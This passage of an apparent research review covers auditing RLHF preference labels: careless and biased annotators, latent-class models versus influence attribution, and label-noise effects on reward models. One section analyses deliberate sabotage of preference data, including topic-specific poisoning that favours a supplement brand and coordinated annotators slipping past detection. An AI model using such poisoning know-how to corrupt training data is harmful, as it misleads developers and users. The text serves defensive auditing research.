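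Carelessness is harder to isolate if most annotators are careless. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that the median annotator in the PRISM dataset gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. Similar prompts can deserve different scores, so this isn't an error rate, but it suggests that an auditor shouldn't expect only a few annotators to be inconsistent.

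A slip by a good annotator barely changes that person's reliability score, since one wrong label in 225 lowers it by less than half a percentage point. The label itself can still stand out if others labelled the same comparison. If an annotator with an accuracy of 0.95 picks B and three colleagues with accuracies of 0.9 pick A, the odds are 38 to 1 that the lone label is wrong. Anthropic-HH has only one label per comparison, so an auditor would have to rely on attribution or on one of the less compute-intensive detectors below. Attribution has a different weakness here, because slips go in all directions. If the validation set was built to expose length bias, a slip towards the shorter response could even look helpful.

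When a minority of annotators has different values, a latent-class model treats the majority's view as true. With attribution, the auditor determines which view counts as true by choosing who labels the validation set. Attribution can also be neutral between the two groups. Suppose the training and validation labels both split 80 to 20 on a question of taste, and the reward model has learned to predict that split. The validation loss is then at its minimum with respect to that question, so a small change in the model's prediction barely affects the loss, and labels from both groups get scores near zero. A model that assumes one true label per comparison can't be neutral in this way. But attribution is neutral only if the validation set represents the population, and the sets that worked best for detecting length bias were deliberately one-sided.

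In the last case, a score of zero is easy to misread. Suppose the validation set contains everyday questions and the wrong label concerns a clause in a Portuguese contract. If the validation responses never differ in legal accuracy, and legal accuracy is unrelated to the other features in the training data, the label scores exactly zero under a linear reward model, whichever response the annotator chose. With a neural network there would probably be some overlap, but the score would still be weak evidence. The closest measured case is Min and colleagues' test with a HelpSteer2 validation set. An auditor could list the comparisons whose gradients are nearly at right angles to every validation gradient, and treat them as unexamined until an expert has labelled similar comparisons.

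### When nearly everyone makes the same mistake

According to *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), the independence assumption behind latent-class models requires that errors come from pure mistakes or inattention, not from biases related to the content of the text. A preference for longer responses is one such bias.

When annotators share a bias, adding more of them can increase confidence in a wrong label. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study a platform that repeatedly asks reviewers whether a label is right. Suppose an unbiased reviewer approves a right label 73% of the time and a wrong one 27% of the time. A platform that treats the reviews as independent multiplies the odds that the label is right by 2.7 for each approval and divides them by 2.7 for each rejection. Now suppose the label wrongly favours the longer response, and the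 reviewers like long responses so much that they approve it 73% of the time. If the platform starts from even odds, after ten reviews it will typically assign a probability of about 99% to the wrong label being right. Yang and colleagues prove that this probability approaches 100% as reviews accumulate whenever the shared bias is stronger than the reviewers' ability to recognise the right answer.

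Their own method tracks two explanations, that the label is right and that the reviewers share a bias. If the platform starts with a 50% chance that the label is right and a 30% chance that the bias is active, its confidence in this example settles at 70%, however many reviewers it asks. To reduce the remaining uncertainty, it needs a new label from a source that the bias affects differently, though that source doesn't have to be unbiased.

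In one simulation by Yang and colleagues, which penalised wrong labels heavily, the method reduced the share of cases that ended with a wrong label being accepted from 15.2% to 4.5%. But they generated the data from their own model and gave the method the true strength of each bias. Their test with real language models used a fact-checking dataset, and they mention preference labelling only as a motivating example. Before using the method, an auditor would need some trusted labels to measure the strength of the length bias.

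The number of trusted labels needed depends on what the biased annotators are measuring. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) simulated panels of 20 automated judges that all shared one bias, and corrected them with 100 or 400 human labels. Judges with preferences opposite to the humans' did little harm, because a few human labels showed that their verdicts needed reversing. The error grew only when the judges were near-copies of each other and measured something partly or wholly unrelated to what the humans valued. At worst, it was about twice the error of a panel of independent judges. By analogy, an auditor would learn much more about quality from a crowd that reliably picked the worse response than from one that only measured length.

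The trusted labels also have to come from people who don't share the bias. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that the usual corrections fail silently if the people who build a reference set share the judges' biases. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a statistical test of whether a language model can replace human annotators, has the same limitation, since a model that repeats the humans' errors agrees with them. An auditor of preference data therefore shouldn't recruit validation labellers from the crowd under audit and give them the same hurried instructions.

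Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without trusted labels. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked language models to judge claims such as "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and, separately, their opposites. If two models accept both a claim and its opposite, they must share an error. Up to 37% of the claims that pairs of models jointly accepted were false, and contradictions alone showed that at least 11% were.

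The equivalent for preferences would be to show annotators the same two responses in both orders. An annotator who picks the left response both times has contradicted themselves, so this test would detect a position bias even if the whole crowd shared it. It would not detect a length bias, because someone who always picks the longer response answers consistently.

Another option is to model the shared bias explicitly. *CARE* (2026) does this for panels of language-model judges by including hidden factors, such as verbosity or formality, that affect all the judges, which relaxes the assumption that causes the problem. The auditor still has to determine which hidden factor is quality and which is verbosity, and agreement alone is unlikely to show this if nearly everyone prefers long responses.

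### Annotators under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that working conditions could also produce a shared error. They hypothesize that annotators who read distressing material for long periods come to prefer responses that validate the user's feelings immediately and put off practical advice. If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from annotators in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the validating response by $\delta$, the average preference in the dataset shifts by $f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split becomes 53 to 47.

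Hiring more people under the same conditions would not reduce this shift. Measuring the reward model's accuracy on held-out labels, the usual check, would not reveal it either if the same annotators supplied those labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that shared conditions make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels carry as much information as those of about 48 independent people.

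The paper sets out a hypothesis, a protocol and a pilot plan for its proposed audit, but no results from real data. The numbers above are illustrations. Most of the paper's evidence that annotators work under strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with little from preference ranking.

The pilot would measure the emotional style of responses from three successive training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, on 200 prompts. It would not examine labels or annotators, so even a successful pilot would not test the hypothesis directly. GPT-4o rated the newly generated comparisons in that model's preference training, so a change in style at that stage would be weak evidence about the state of human annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that the pilot can't establish a cause and describe it as a validation of their measures.

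A company with its own records could run a better test by comparing labels that annotators gave to similar response pairs early and late in a shift, or before and after a batch of distressing prompts. Detecting a 15-point difference would take about 170 independent labels in each condition. Without such records, the company would have to compare its whole dataset with labels from rested annotators and look for a 3-point difference, which would take about 4,300 labels from each group. Attribution methods could use the rested annotators' labels as a validation set. A latent-class model would detect the strain only if it affected some annotators much more than others.

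### Cheaper detectors

The simplest alternative to both methods is to use the reward model's own loss, which should catch isolated mistakes on easy comparisons. It should do badly on a shared bias, because a reward model that has learned the bias assigns fairly high probability to the biased labels. In Min and colleagues' tests with planted biases, the reward model's confidence did only somewhat better than guessing. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* extends this idea by estimating a separate reliability weight for every comparison. With that many weights, the method could fit almost any set of labels, so it has to assume that most comparisons are reliable, and a widespread bias violates that assumption.

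Mauck and Mueller (2023), in *Use Cleanlab to Improve LLMs*, show that automated screening can at least find blatant errors. Their company's software flagged an Anthropic-HH comparison in which the user asked how to make a piñata. The rejected response answered the question, while the chosen one only described what a piñata is. The post advertises the software and gives two examples but no error rate.

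A committee of reward models trained on other data gives a more independent check on the labels. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) ran eight publicly available reward models on Anthropic-HH. For 7% of comparisons, none of the eight agreed with the human label, and for another 19%, only one to three did. In one comparison, a user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas, and the annotator chose a response suggesting that they ask the dog over one recommending a bed and some toys.

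Three people then relabelled 40 comparisons from each level of agreement, with the extra options "both are good" and "both are bad". Among the comparisons where the whole committee and most of these reviewers rejected the original label, Yeh and colleagues classed 64% of the problems as clear mislabelling. This figure isn't the committee's precision, because it excludes cases where the reviewers sided with the original annotator. Questions of taste, such as whether to suggest shopping or a zoo to a traveller, tended to split the committee, so an auditor who flags only unanimous rejections should be less likely to flag minority preferences as errors.

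Today's reward models are better than the ones in that committee, but more recent work gives less reason to think that their errors are independent. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. With one method of reading the models' internal activations, mixing families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. They also cite evidence that models' errors become more correlated as models become more capable. If every model in a committee had learned to reward length, the committee would approve labels from annotators who also favor longer responses.

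An LLM judge can catch some biased labels without any training. GPT-4o detected Min and colleagues' planted length errors nearly as well as influence scores did, but it did not come close on sycophancy. LLM judges also have well-documented biases, including towards longer responses and their own text. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that when several judges filter preference data together, the result depends on both the accuracy of each judge and how much their errors overlap.

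Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data in *Clean First, Align Later*. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored the resulting policies' responses with a separate reward model. The table gives the average scores for some of the methods. The committee had six members. The two added datasets are UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers safety.

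| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove labels with the smallest margins | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Remove labels that GPT-4o rejects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Remove labels that most of the committee rejects | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse labels that most of the committee rejects | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
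| Remove labels that the whole committee rejects | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the labels that most of the committee rejected gave the highest score on all four datasets. Yeh and Li conclude that several judges work better than one and that removing suspect labels is generally better than reversing them. One reason is that many of the flagged HelpSteer2 comparisons had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, and reversing a label can't fix a poor prompt.

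These scores are weak evidence that the committee found wrong labels. Keeping the most complex prompts ignores the labels, yet it raised the score considerably on two datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the labels that the whole committee rejected cut the score almost in half, while removing those labels and many more raised it by a third. Label quality can hardly explain both results, so some training runs were probably unstable. The scoring model may also favor the same kinds of responses as the committee. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without known errors, they can't measure what share of the bad labels each method found or how many good ones it flagged.

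### A head-to-head test

No published study appears to have tested a latent-class model and influence scores on the same preference data. Yeh and Li's benchmark includes neither method. The two lines of research use different datasets, and one reports win rates while the other reports detection rates.

MultiPref would suit a direct test because it has four labels per comparison and identifies the annotators. Researchers could make several copies and plant a different error in each: random labels from ten annotators, isolated reversals scattered across all annotators, a length bias in 80% of annotators, and wrong labels on a subject missing from the validation set. In another copy, they could give a fifth of the annotators a consistent preference for technical explanations. Those labels would not be errors, so any that a method flagged would be false alarms.

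Each method would rank individual labels, and the researchers would report AUC and precision for each kind of error. The latent-class model should receive the trusted validation labels too, as comparisons with known answers. Otherwise, attribution might do better only because it used those labels. The reward model's loss and a committee vote would be simple baselines.

The original labels need a separate test, because methods that find planted errors may miss natural ones. Reviewers could recheck the 200 most suspect labels from each method, mixed with 200 random ones, without knowing which were which. Checking 200 labels per method would be enough to distinguish a precision of 45% from one of 30%. Where possible, the reviewers should be the original annotators, since only they can say whether they would withdraw a label.

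### Combining the methods

The easiest way to combine the two methods is to average the influence scores of each annotator's labels, because an average over 225 labels may be informative even when each score is noisy. Suppose that scores for right and wrong labels follow two normal distributions with equal spread, and that the AUC is 0.80. The average score of the half-attentive annotator from the first case would be about three and a half standard errors above that of a careful colleague with 5% errors. If the AUC were only 0.60, the gap would be little more than one standard error, and it would take around 2,000 labels each to separate the two annotators equally well. The AUC for random carelessness may well be closer to 0.60, because the 0.80 comes from a planted bias and a validation set chosen to expose it.

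The sum of an annotator's scores, divided by the size of the dataset, estimates how much the validation loss would fall if the developer removed all of that person's labels. The estimate assumes a small change, so it works best for annotators who contributed a small share of the data.

Annotators' average attribution scores can mislead if some annotators judged comparisons that produce larger gradients. In a dataset like MultiPref, where several people judge each comparison, a simple correction is to compare each annotator only with the others who judged the same comparisons. People who choose the same response get identical scores because their labels are identical, so only the comparisons where they voted differently affect the result.

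An auditor can learn more about an individual label by comparing the methods' results. A label that other annotators outvoted and that also looks harmful is a good candidate for rechecking. A harmful label on which everyone agreed may point to a shared bias, or to a validation set that reflects unusual preferences. An outvoted label that looks helpful could come from an expert or a member of a minority, so the auditor should hesitate before deleting it. Huang and colleagues' method uses only the votes, so it can't distinguish outvoted labels that look helpful from those that look harmful.

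An auditor can also look for what the harmful labels have in common, as Min and colleagues did for their simulated labeller, Bob. Repeating the analysis for each annotator would show whether only one annotator prefers long responses or nearly all of them do.

Trusted labels can also improve latent-class models. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that an auditor who already knows the annotators' error rates can correct the average label even if their errors aren't independent. The correction assumes that error rates don't vary with the content, so for length bias the auditor would need separate rates for comparisons where the longer response is better and where the shorter one is. Estimating both rates for every annotator would take many trusted comparisons. A bias that nearly everyone shares takes fewer comparisons to measure, because the auditor can pool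 all the annotators' answers to the same few dozen.

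## Can either method catch deliberate sabotage?

How a saboteur looks to an auditor depends largely on which labels the saboteur chooses to get wrong. An annotator who reverses every label disagrees with careful colleagues about almost everything. One who is honest except on a chosen topic looks like a good annotator who made a few mistakes. Members of a coordinated group look like several people who independently reached the same judgement.

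Studies show that a small share of bad comparisons can do harm, but they don't agree on how small. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that adding bad comparisons equal to 1–5% of a preference dataset changed the trained model's behaviour, and that the additions were hard to detect. *SAFER* (2025), a study of the internal features of reward models, cites other work in which less than 1% was enough. But *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that misleading a model trained on a fixed dataset may take a large number of bad comparisons. Ordinary annotators also have less freedom than someone who can add comparisons, because they only choose between responses that others supply.

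### An annotator who reverses every label

Suppose an annotator judges correctly 90% of the time but always reports the opposite. Only 10% of their labels are right, but an auditor who notices can flip them all and get labels that are 90% accurate. In the weighted vote described earlier, this annotator has a weight of −2.20, while an equally skilled honest annotator has a weight of +2.20 and one who labels at random has a weight of zero. A consistent saboteur is therefore more useful to an auditor than a random labeler. The saboteur is also easy to spot, because on 20 comparisons with clear answers they would get about two right, while the random labeler would get about ten.

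The signed trust coefficient makes this correction automatically by turning negative. Hosseini and colleagues tested their version, TriTrust-PBRL, on simulated control tasks. In these tasks, a reward model learns from comparisons of a robot's or animated figure's behaviour, and a policy trains against the reward model. In the main tests, three simulated annotators were reliable and one reversed every label. No two annotators judged the same pair, so a majority vote was impossible.

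On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a target area, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, while a policy trained on the true reward succeeded every time. PEBBLE, the standard method TriTrust-PBRL builds on, gives all annotators equal weight, and its success rate stayed near zero. MCP, which mixes comparisons together to dilute wrong labels, also stayed near zero. RIME, which filters out suspicious comparisons, succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL. On a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800, and the best of the three baselines scored at most 570. The gaps were smaller when the fourth annotator guessed at random.

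RIME and MCP look for individual bad comparisons and were not designed to handle an annotator who reverses every preference, as Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge. A fairer comparison is with a version of TriTrust-PBRL that replaces its trust coefficient with Crowd-BT's probability that an annotator flips the label, which can also represent someone who consistently reverses preferences. On a walking task, that version levelled off at about 850 and later fell to roughly 700, while TriTrust-PBRL stayed at about 950. The test covered only one mix of annotators.

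Results from the walking task also support the idea that an annotator who reverses every label is more useful than one who guesses. With two reliable annotators and two who guessed, the policy scored 533 after 500 comparisons if the fifth annotator reversed every label, and 263 if the fifth guessed too. The difference disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. Replacing a guesser with a reverser helped in three of the four matched pairs of this kind.

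The method can reverse the right person's labels only if it learns the reward in the correct orientation, and the mirror ambiguity means it might not. In a separate simulation without a policy, Hosseini and colleagues tried all 66 possible mixes of ten annotators who were each reliable, guessing or reversing. When reliable annotators outnumbered reversers, the method learned the correct orientation in about 99% of runs. With equal numbers it did about as well as chance, and with more reversers it learned the reward backwards. Guessers made little difference, so reliable annotators don't need to be a majority of the group.

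None of these experiments used language data or people. The simulated reversers were also unusually consistent, which a human saboteur has no reason to be. When Hosseini and colleagues made the reverser honest half or three quarters of the time, its trust coefficient ended up near zero or slightly positive. The method gave that annotator less weight but could no longer recover the reversed labels.

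### An annotator who is honest except on one topic

Consider again the annotator who labels honestly except when a prompt mentions insomnia, and then favours a certain brand of supplement. Suppose insomnia accounts for 2% of their labels, their judgement is 90% accurate, and they reverse all of those labels. Their overall accuracy is

$$0.98 \times 0.9 + 0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.884$$

The sabotage lowers the annotator's accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. With 225 labels, the margin of error is about four points, even if the auditor knows every right answer. Reliably detecting the drop would take about 3,000 labels, and the auditor would still have to know that the annotator's honest accuracy was 90% rather than 88%.

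The high score makes the sabotage more effective. The saboteur's vote has a weight of 2.03, while two honest colleagues with accuracies of 0.7 have a combined weight of 1.69. On insomnia, a latent-class model would therefore produce the saboteur's label, whereas a simple majority vote would have produced the colleagues' label.

Scoring each annotator by topic would help. The saboteur's 225 labels are spread over 50 topics, so four or five are on insomnia, and probably all of those will be wrong. An honest annotator with 90% accuracy would get four out of four wrong only once in 10,000 cases. MultiPref's 227 annotators and 50 topics would give 11,350 combinations, so the auditor should expect about one false alarm. But if honest annotators are only 70% accurate on these topics, the expected number of false alarms rises to about 90. The auditor also has to infer the right answers from the other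 votes, so this check can produce a list of cases to read but can't prove sabotage.

Attribution doesn't depend on the annotator's reputation, but it can miss sabotaged labels if no validation comparison tests what they teach, which here is a preference for the brand. The wrong label about a Portuguese contract can go undetected for the same reason. Ordinary differences between the responses, such as length, may even make the sabotaged labels look helpful.

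If the validation set covers the topic, attribution could work very well. Few other comparisons teach the model about the brand, so the loss has low curvature in that direction and the inverse Hessian increases the influence scores of the sabotaged labels. No one appears to have tested this on preference data with a topic-specific saboteur.

A random validation set may easily miss the topic. If 2% of prompts mention insomnia, 50 random comparisons have a 36% chance of including none of them. If only 0.2% do, the chance is 90%. A comparison on the topic helps only if its two responses differ in whether they recommend the brand. An auditor should therefore choose validation comparisons for topics that someone has a motive to manipulate, such as commercial products, elections or medical advice.

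This saboteur is hard to find, but 2% of one person's labels is only four or five of MultiPref's 41,844, or about 0.01%. That is far less than the shares in the published studies. The risk is greater on a rare topic, where there may be few honest labels to counteract the bad ones.

### A coordinated group

Latent-class models assume that annotators make errors independently, and a coordinated group violates that assumption. Members who always give the same answer as each other look like experts, as did the two annotators who always picked the longer response, so the model gives their votes more weight.

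Coordination need not be malicious. *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* (Song, Liu and Zhang, 2021) lists three common forms: workers who answer together, workers who copy others, and one person with several accounts. Annotators who all paste their comparisons into the same chatbot would produce a similar pattern.

To detect a coordinated group, an auditor can check whether its members agree with each other more than their agreement with everyone else would predict. Suppose all annotators are 70% accurate. Two who work independently agree on 58% of comparisons. If two coordinate on half of the comparisons, without becoming more or less accurate, they agree on 79%. Independent annotators would need accuracies of about 88% to agree that often, and would then agree with their 70%-accurate colleagues on 65% of comparisons. The coordinating pair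 agrees with those colleagues on only 58%, so high accuracy cannot explain how often the two agree with each other.

Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, turn this into a test that needs no correct answers. For independent annotators, the earlier formula makes $2c-1$, where $c$ is an agreement rate, the product of two annotators' edges over guessing. If $e_{ij}$ is that quantity for annotators $i$ and $j$, then any four independent annotators satisfy

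$$e_{12}\,e_{34} = e_{14}\,e_{23}$$

because both sides contain the same four edges. In the example, both sides are normally 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.026. If annotators 1 and 2 coordinate, the left side becomes 0.58 × 0.16 = 0.093. Jaffe and colleagues' test uses covariances instead of agreement rates, and adds up such discrepancies for each pair over all choices of the other two annotators. On predictions from more than 100 programs for finding DNA mutations, the resulting map of dependence resembled the one calculated with the correct answers.

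Song and colleagues instead estimate a probability of collusion for every pair of workers, with a penalty that sets most of these probabilities to zero. In one simulation, five of ten workers always gave the same random answer. Majority voting and models that assume independence were right only about half the time, while the collusion model exceeded 80% when it had enough tasks. In another simulation, three workers coordinated on wrong answers. An ordinary latent-class model identified them when they were always wrong, but failed when they answered honestly on half of the tasks.

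The results on real data are less convincing. In a dataset where workers identified birds, Song and colleagues' method flagged 446, 305 or none of the 741 pairs of workers as colluding, depending on which model of honest workers it used. It flagged none when it used the model that inferred the correct answers most accurately. The method did better on a dataset of product ratings in which the colluding workers had admitted to colluding. It recovered most of the true pattern of collusion but also made some false detections.

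Traganitis and Giannakis, in *Identifying Dependent Annotators in Crowdsourcing*, sort annotators into groups before combining their votes. On the same bird images, this raised the Dawid-Skene model's accuracy from 88.0% to 91.6%, about four more images out of 108. On a larger dataset labelled by computer programs, it raised the model's accuracy from 48% to 74%, but a plain majority vote reached 75%. The method needs to know the number of groups, and in simulations poor grouping sometimes gave worse results than ignoring dependence. More data didn't help a model that still assumed independence.

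In their earlier work on adversaries, Traganitis and Giannakis simulated 60 annotators, 30% of whom coordinated on wrong answers. Their method identified the adversaries almost perfectly when those adversaries answered all other items correctly. When the adversaries made ordinary mistakes elsewhere and coordinated on only a small share of items, the method put everyone in one group and detected nothing. A group that coordinates only on insomnia would probably escape detection too.

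*Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) goes further and argues that collusion can't be detected without some correct answers. That is too strong if it refers to dependence between annotators, which the tests above can detect from the labels alone. The claim is closer to the truth for sabotage, because the tests can't show which group is right or why its members agree. Domain experts or a minority with shared values can look much the same as saboteurs. If every annotator colludes, there is no independent behaviour to compare theirs with.

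These tests also need annotators who labeled many of the same comparisons, and the average pair of annotators in MultiPref shares far too few to distinguish 79% agreement from 58%. Pooling pairs would help only if the auditor already suspected a particular group.

Attribution doesn't assume that annotators label independently, so coordination doesn't make a group look more trustworthy. Coordination can still make individual labels harder to detect. If ten times as many labels train the reward model toward the same rare preference, removing any one of them changes little, and each label's influence score falls to roughly a tenth. Adding up the scores of similar labels would recover most of the lost signal, provided the validation set covers that preference.

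### Making sabotage harder during data collection

Defences applied before the audit are more dependable, because both methods have such large blind spots. Golden questions, which have known answers, quickly expose someone who reverses every label. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey, also lists them among the ways to detect colluders. Song and colleagues note that they would easily expose a large group that always answers wrongly, which their own method can miss. Golden questions must cover a topic to catch someone who sabotages only that topic. If a topic makes up 2% of prompts, twenty random golden questions have about a two-thirds chance of missing it entirely.

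Repeated labelling works best if the developer assigns comparisons at random. Suppose ten of MultiPref's 227 annotators colluded. They would supply 4.4% of the labels, but with random assignment they would cast at least three of the four votes on only about three of the 10,461 comparisons, and two of the four on roughly 100 more. If annotators could choose their own comparisons, the group could concentrate its votes. With one label per comparison, as in Anthropic-HH, no other annotators would outvote the group.

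Limiting each annotator's share of the data would reduce the damage one person can do. At one stage, about 20 people produced most of Anthropic's data, supplying about 4% each, which is within the range that changed models' behaviour in Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments. With a limit of 0.5%, supplying that much would take eight people or one person with eight accounts, so the limit's effectiveness would depend on how well the developer checks annotators' identities.

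Developers can also limit the effect of bad comparisons they fail to find. Baumgärtner and colleagues report that poisoning was less effective when the reward model and the language model trained on separate data. This leaves each model with less training data, but developers don't have to guess which topic a saboteur has chosen.

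## How much do wrong labels damage a reward model?

Label errors that fall at random do less damage than their number suggests. Suppose careful annotators prefer response A with probability $p$, and random mistakes then reverse each label with probability $e$, whatever the comparison. The probability of a label for A becomes

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p-\tfrac12)$. Every preference moves the same proportion of the way towards an even split, and none crosses it if $e$ is below one half. With $e = 0.2$, a preference of 82% becomes 69%, so A is still preferred. Liu and colleagues' careless annotators fit this model. Someone who flips a coin on 40% of comparisons reverses half of those labels, so $e = 0.2$.

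The table converts the new probabilities back into margins.

| Margin without errors | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.39 |

Wide margins shrink the most because no preference can look stronger than $1-e$. At 20%, the largest possible margin is 1.39.

Wrong labels do damage by reducing how much information each label carries. On close comparisons, they multiply the better response's lead by $1-2e$ but hardly change the random scatter in the labels, so a developer needs $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels for the same precision. That is 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. The smaller margins aren't a problem in themselves. Best-of-N picks the same response if every score halves, and in reinforcement learning, halving the scores has the same effect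 as doubling the KL penalty, which a developer can undo.

With 20% random errors, 100,000 labels are about as useful as 36,000 correct ones. An audit that found and deleted every error would leave 80,000 correct labels, roughly doubling the effective amount of data.

### Reversing labels in Anthropic-HH

Wu, who also ran the choice-blindness study, trained reward models on Anthropic-HH after randomly reversing 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the 160,800 training labels. He built them from DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), then tested the trained models on 8,552 unaltered comparisons. He estimates that reversing 16.3% of the labels halves the average margin for DeBERTa, while Gemma's halves at 32.6%.

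The DeBERTa figure is about what the formula predicts. Under the formula, small margins halve when 25% of labels are wrong, and a margin of 3 halves at about 15%. Gemma's margins shrank less than predicted. However, Wu tested no rate between 30% and 50%, so the 32.6% figure depends on the curve he fitted across that gap.

Accuracy changed much less. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. At 50% it fell by 17.4 points, to chance level. The test labels also contain errors, so the measured losses are smaller than the true ones. If between 10% and 25% of the test labels are wrong, the true loss at 10% corruption was 1.1 to 1.8 points.

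Wu concludes that the standard accuracy check can't detect corruption that has badly weakened the reward signal. That's true of the margins between scores, but accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and random errors mostly don't change that. It is more worrying that DeBERTa ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the clean model at 10% corruption, and 20% at 30%. Accuracy barely moved because some rankings became correct while others became wrong. Some of this disagreement would also appear between two clean training runs with different random seeds.

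The reward models also came to rely more on length. The Pearson correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.22 with 10% of labels wrong and 0.29 with 30% wrong, then fell to 0.15 at 50%. Wu's headline figure, a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, compares a Pearson correlation with a rank correlation. The formula doesn't predict the rise up to 30%, because random errors weaken the evidence for length and for quality equally. A likely explanation is that length is easy to learn, so a model can still learn it from labels that are too noisy for it to learn subtler qualities. At 50% the labels carry no information, so any remaining link with length must come from the base model or from chance.

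Wu then tested the reward models with best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring of N responses. He generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, picked among them with each corrupted model, and scored the picks with a clean model of the same kind. Picking with the clean model improved this score by 0.335, while picking with the model trained on 50% corruption gave no improvement. The test measures how well each corrupted model's picks match the clean model's preferences, so it can't show whether the responses were any better. If the clean model overrates long answers, so does the test. Wu also points out that every corrupted model's own scores kept rising with N, which he calls an illusion of optimisation. But this would happen whatever the scores measured, because the highest of 64 scores will on average exceed the highest of 8.

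### Are errors on close comparisons worse?

Wu's most surprising result is that reversing the labels on the 30% of training comparisons with the lowest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the 30% with the highest margins left it largely intact. DeBERTa disagreed with the clean model on 40% of test pairs after the low-margin reversals and 23% after the high-margin ones.

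Reversed labels do more damage on clear comparisons than on close ones. Suppose 30% of comparisons have a margin of 3, 40% a margin of 1 and 30% a margin of 0.2. With correct labels, the better response wins 49 percentage points more often than the worse one. Reversing the closest comparisons reduces that lead only to 43 points, because those labels were almost random. Reversing the clearest ones instead puts the better response 6 points behind. Wu suggests that close comparisons drive most of the learning, which is true when labels are correct, but a reversed label on a clear comparison affects the model even more.

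Wu doesn't specify which model supplied the margins, or whether he sorted them by absolute or signed value. If he used signed margins, the lowest 30% would mostly be labels that the model contradicts, and reversing them should help. Two other studies found that reversing such labels helps. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that reversing the 10% of labels with the lowest average preference difference reduced the harm from incorrect data. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of Anthropic-HH labels that its reward model contradicted, and a policy trained on the result improved on its starting model more than a policy trained on the original labels did.

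So the result is puzzling on either reading. An accidental swap of the two groups would produce this pattern, but nothing in the paper shows that one happened. If Wu published a list of the reversed comparisons, others could recompute their margins with an independent reward model. A better test would use labels from a gold reward model, so that the true margins are known. Researchers could repeat the test with human labels by reversing slight preferences in one copy of MultiPref and the same number of strong preferences in another.

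An earlier experiment found that three kinds of labeling error did similar harm at the same overall error rate. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) used an 11-billion-parameter gold model to label responses, added either uniformly random errors or one of two kinds that mostly affect close comparisons, and then trained policies with DPO. But the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference between the three kinds. At low rates none of them did much harm, and at high rates even the errors meant for close comparisons affected nearly all comparisons.

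### How much noise is there, and what does it cost?

Gao and colleagues also collected estimates of how noisy preference labels are, counting any departure from a reference judgement, such as an expert's, as noise. In one benchmark, 19–37% of crowdworkers' preferences were noisy by this definition, and the rates for reward models and AI judges were mostly similar. These figures include legitimate disagreement, so they probably overstate the rate of label errors.

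In their experiments, the policies' win rate against the starting model fell slowly until the noise became severe. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points, though policies still beat the starting model at 45%. This roughly matches the $1/(1-2e)^2$ formula, since the information in each label falls by about a third as the error rate rises from 0 to 10%, but by three quarters as it rises from 30% to 40%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) likewise found reward models fairly robust on every dataset it tested when 30% of labels were reversed.

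In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B as a reward model on HelpSteer2 comparisons with seven levels of preference strength, replacing a share of the labels with random ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons, fell as follows.

| Labels replaced | Equivalent share reversed | Average accuracy | Accuracy on hard chat questions |
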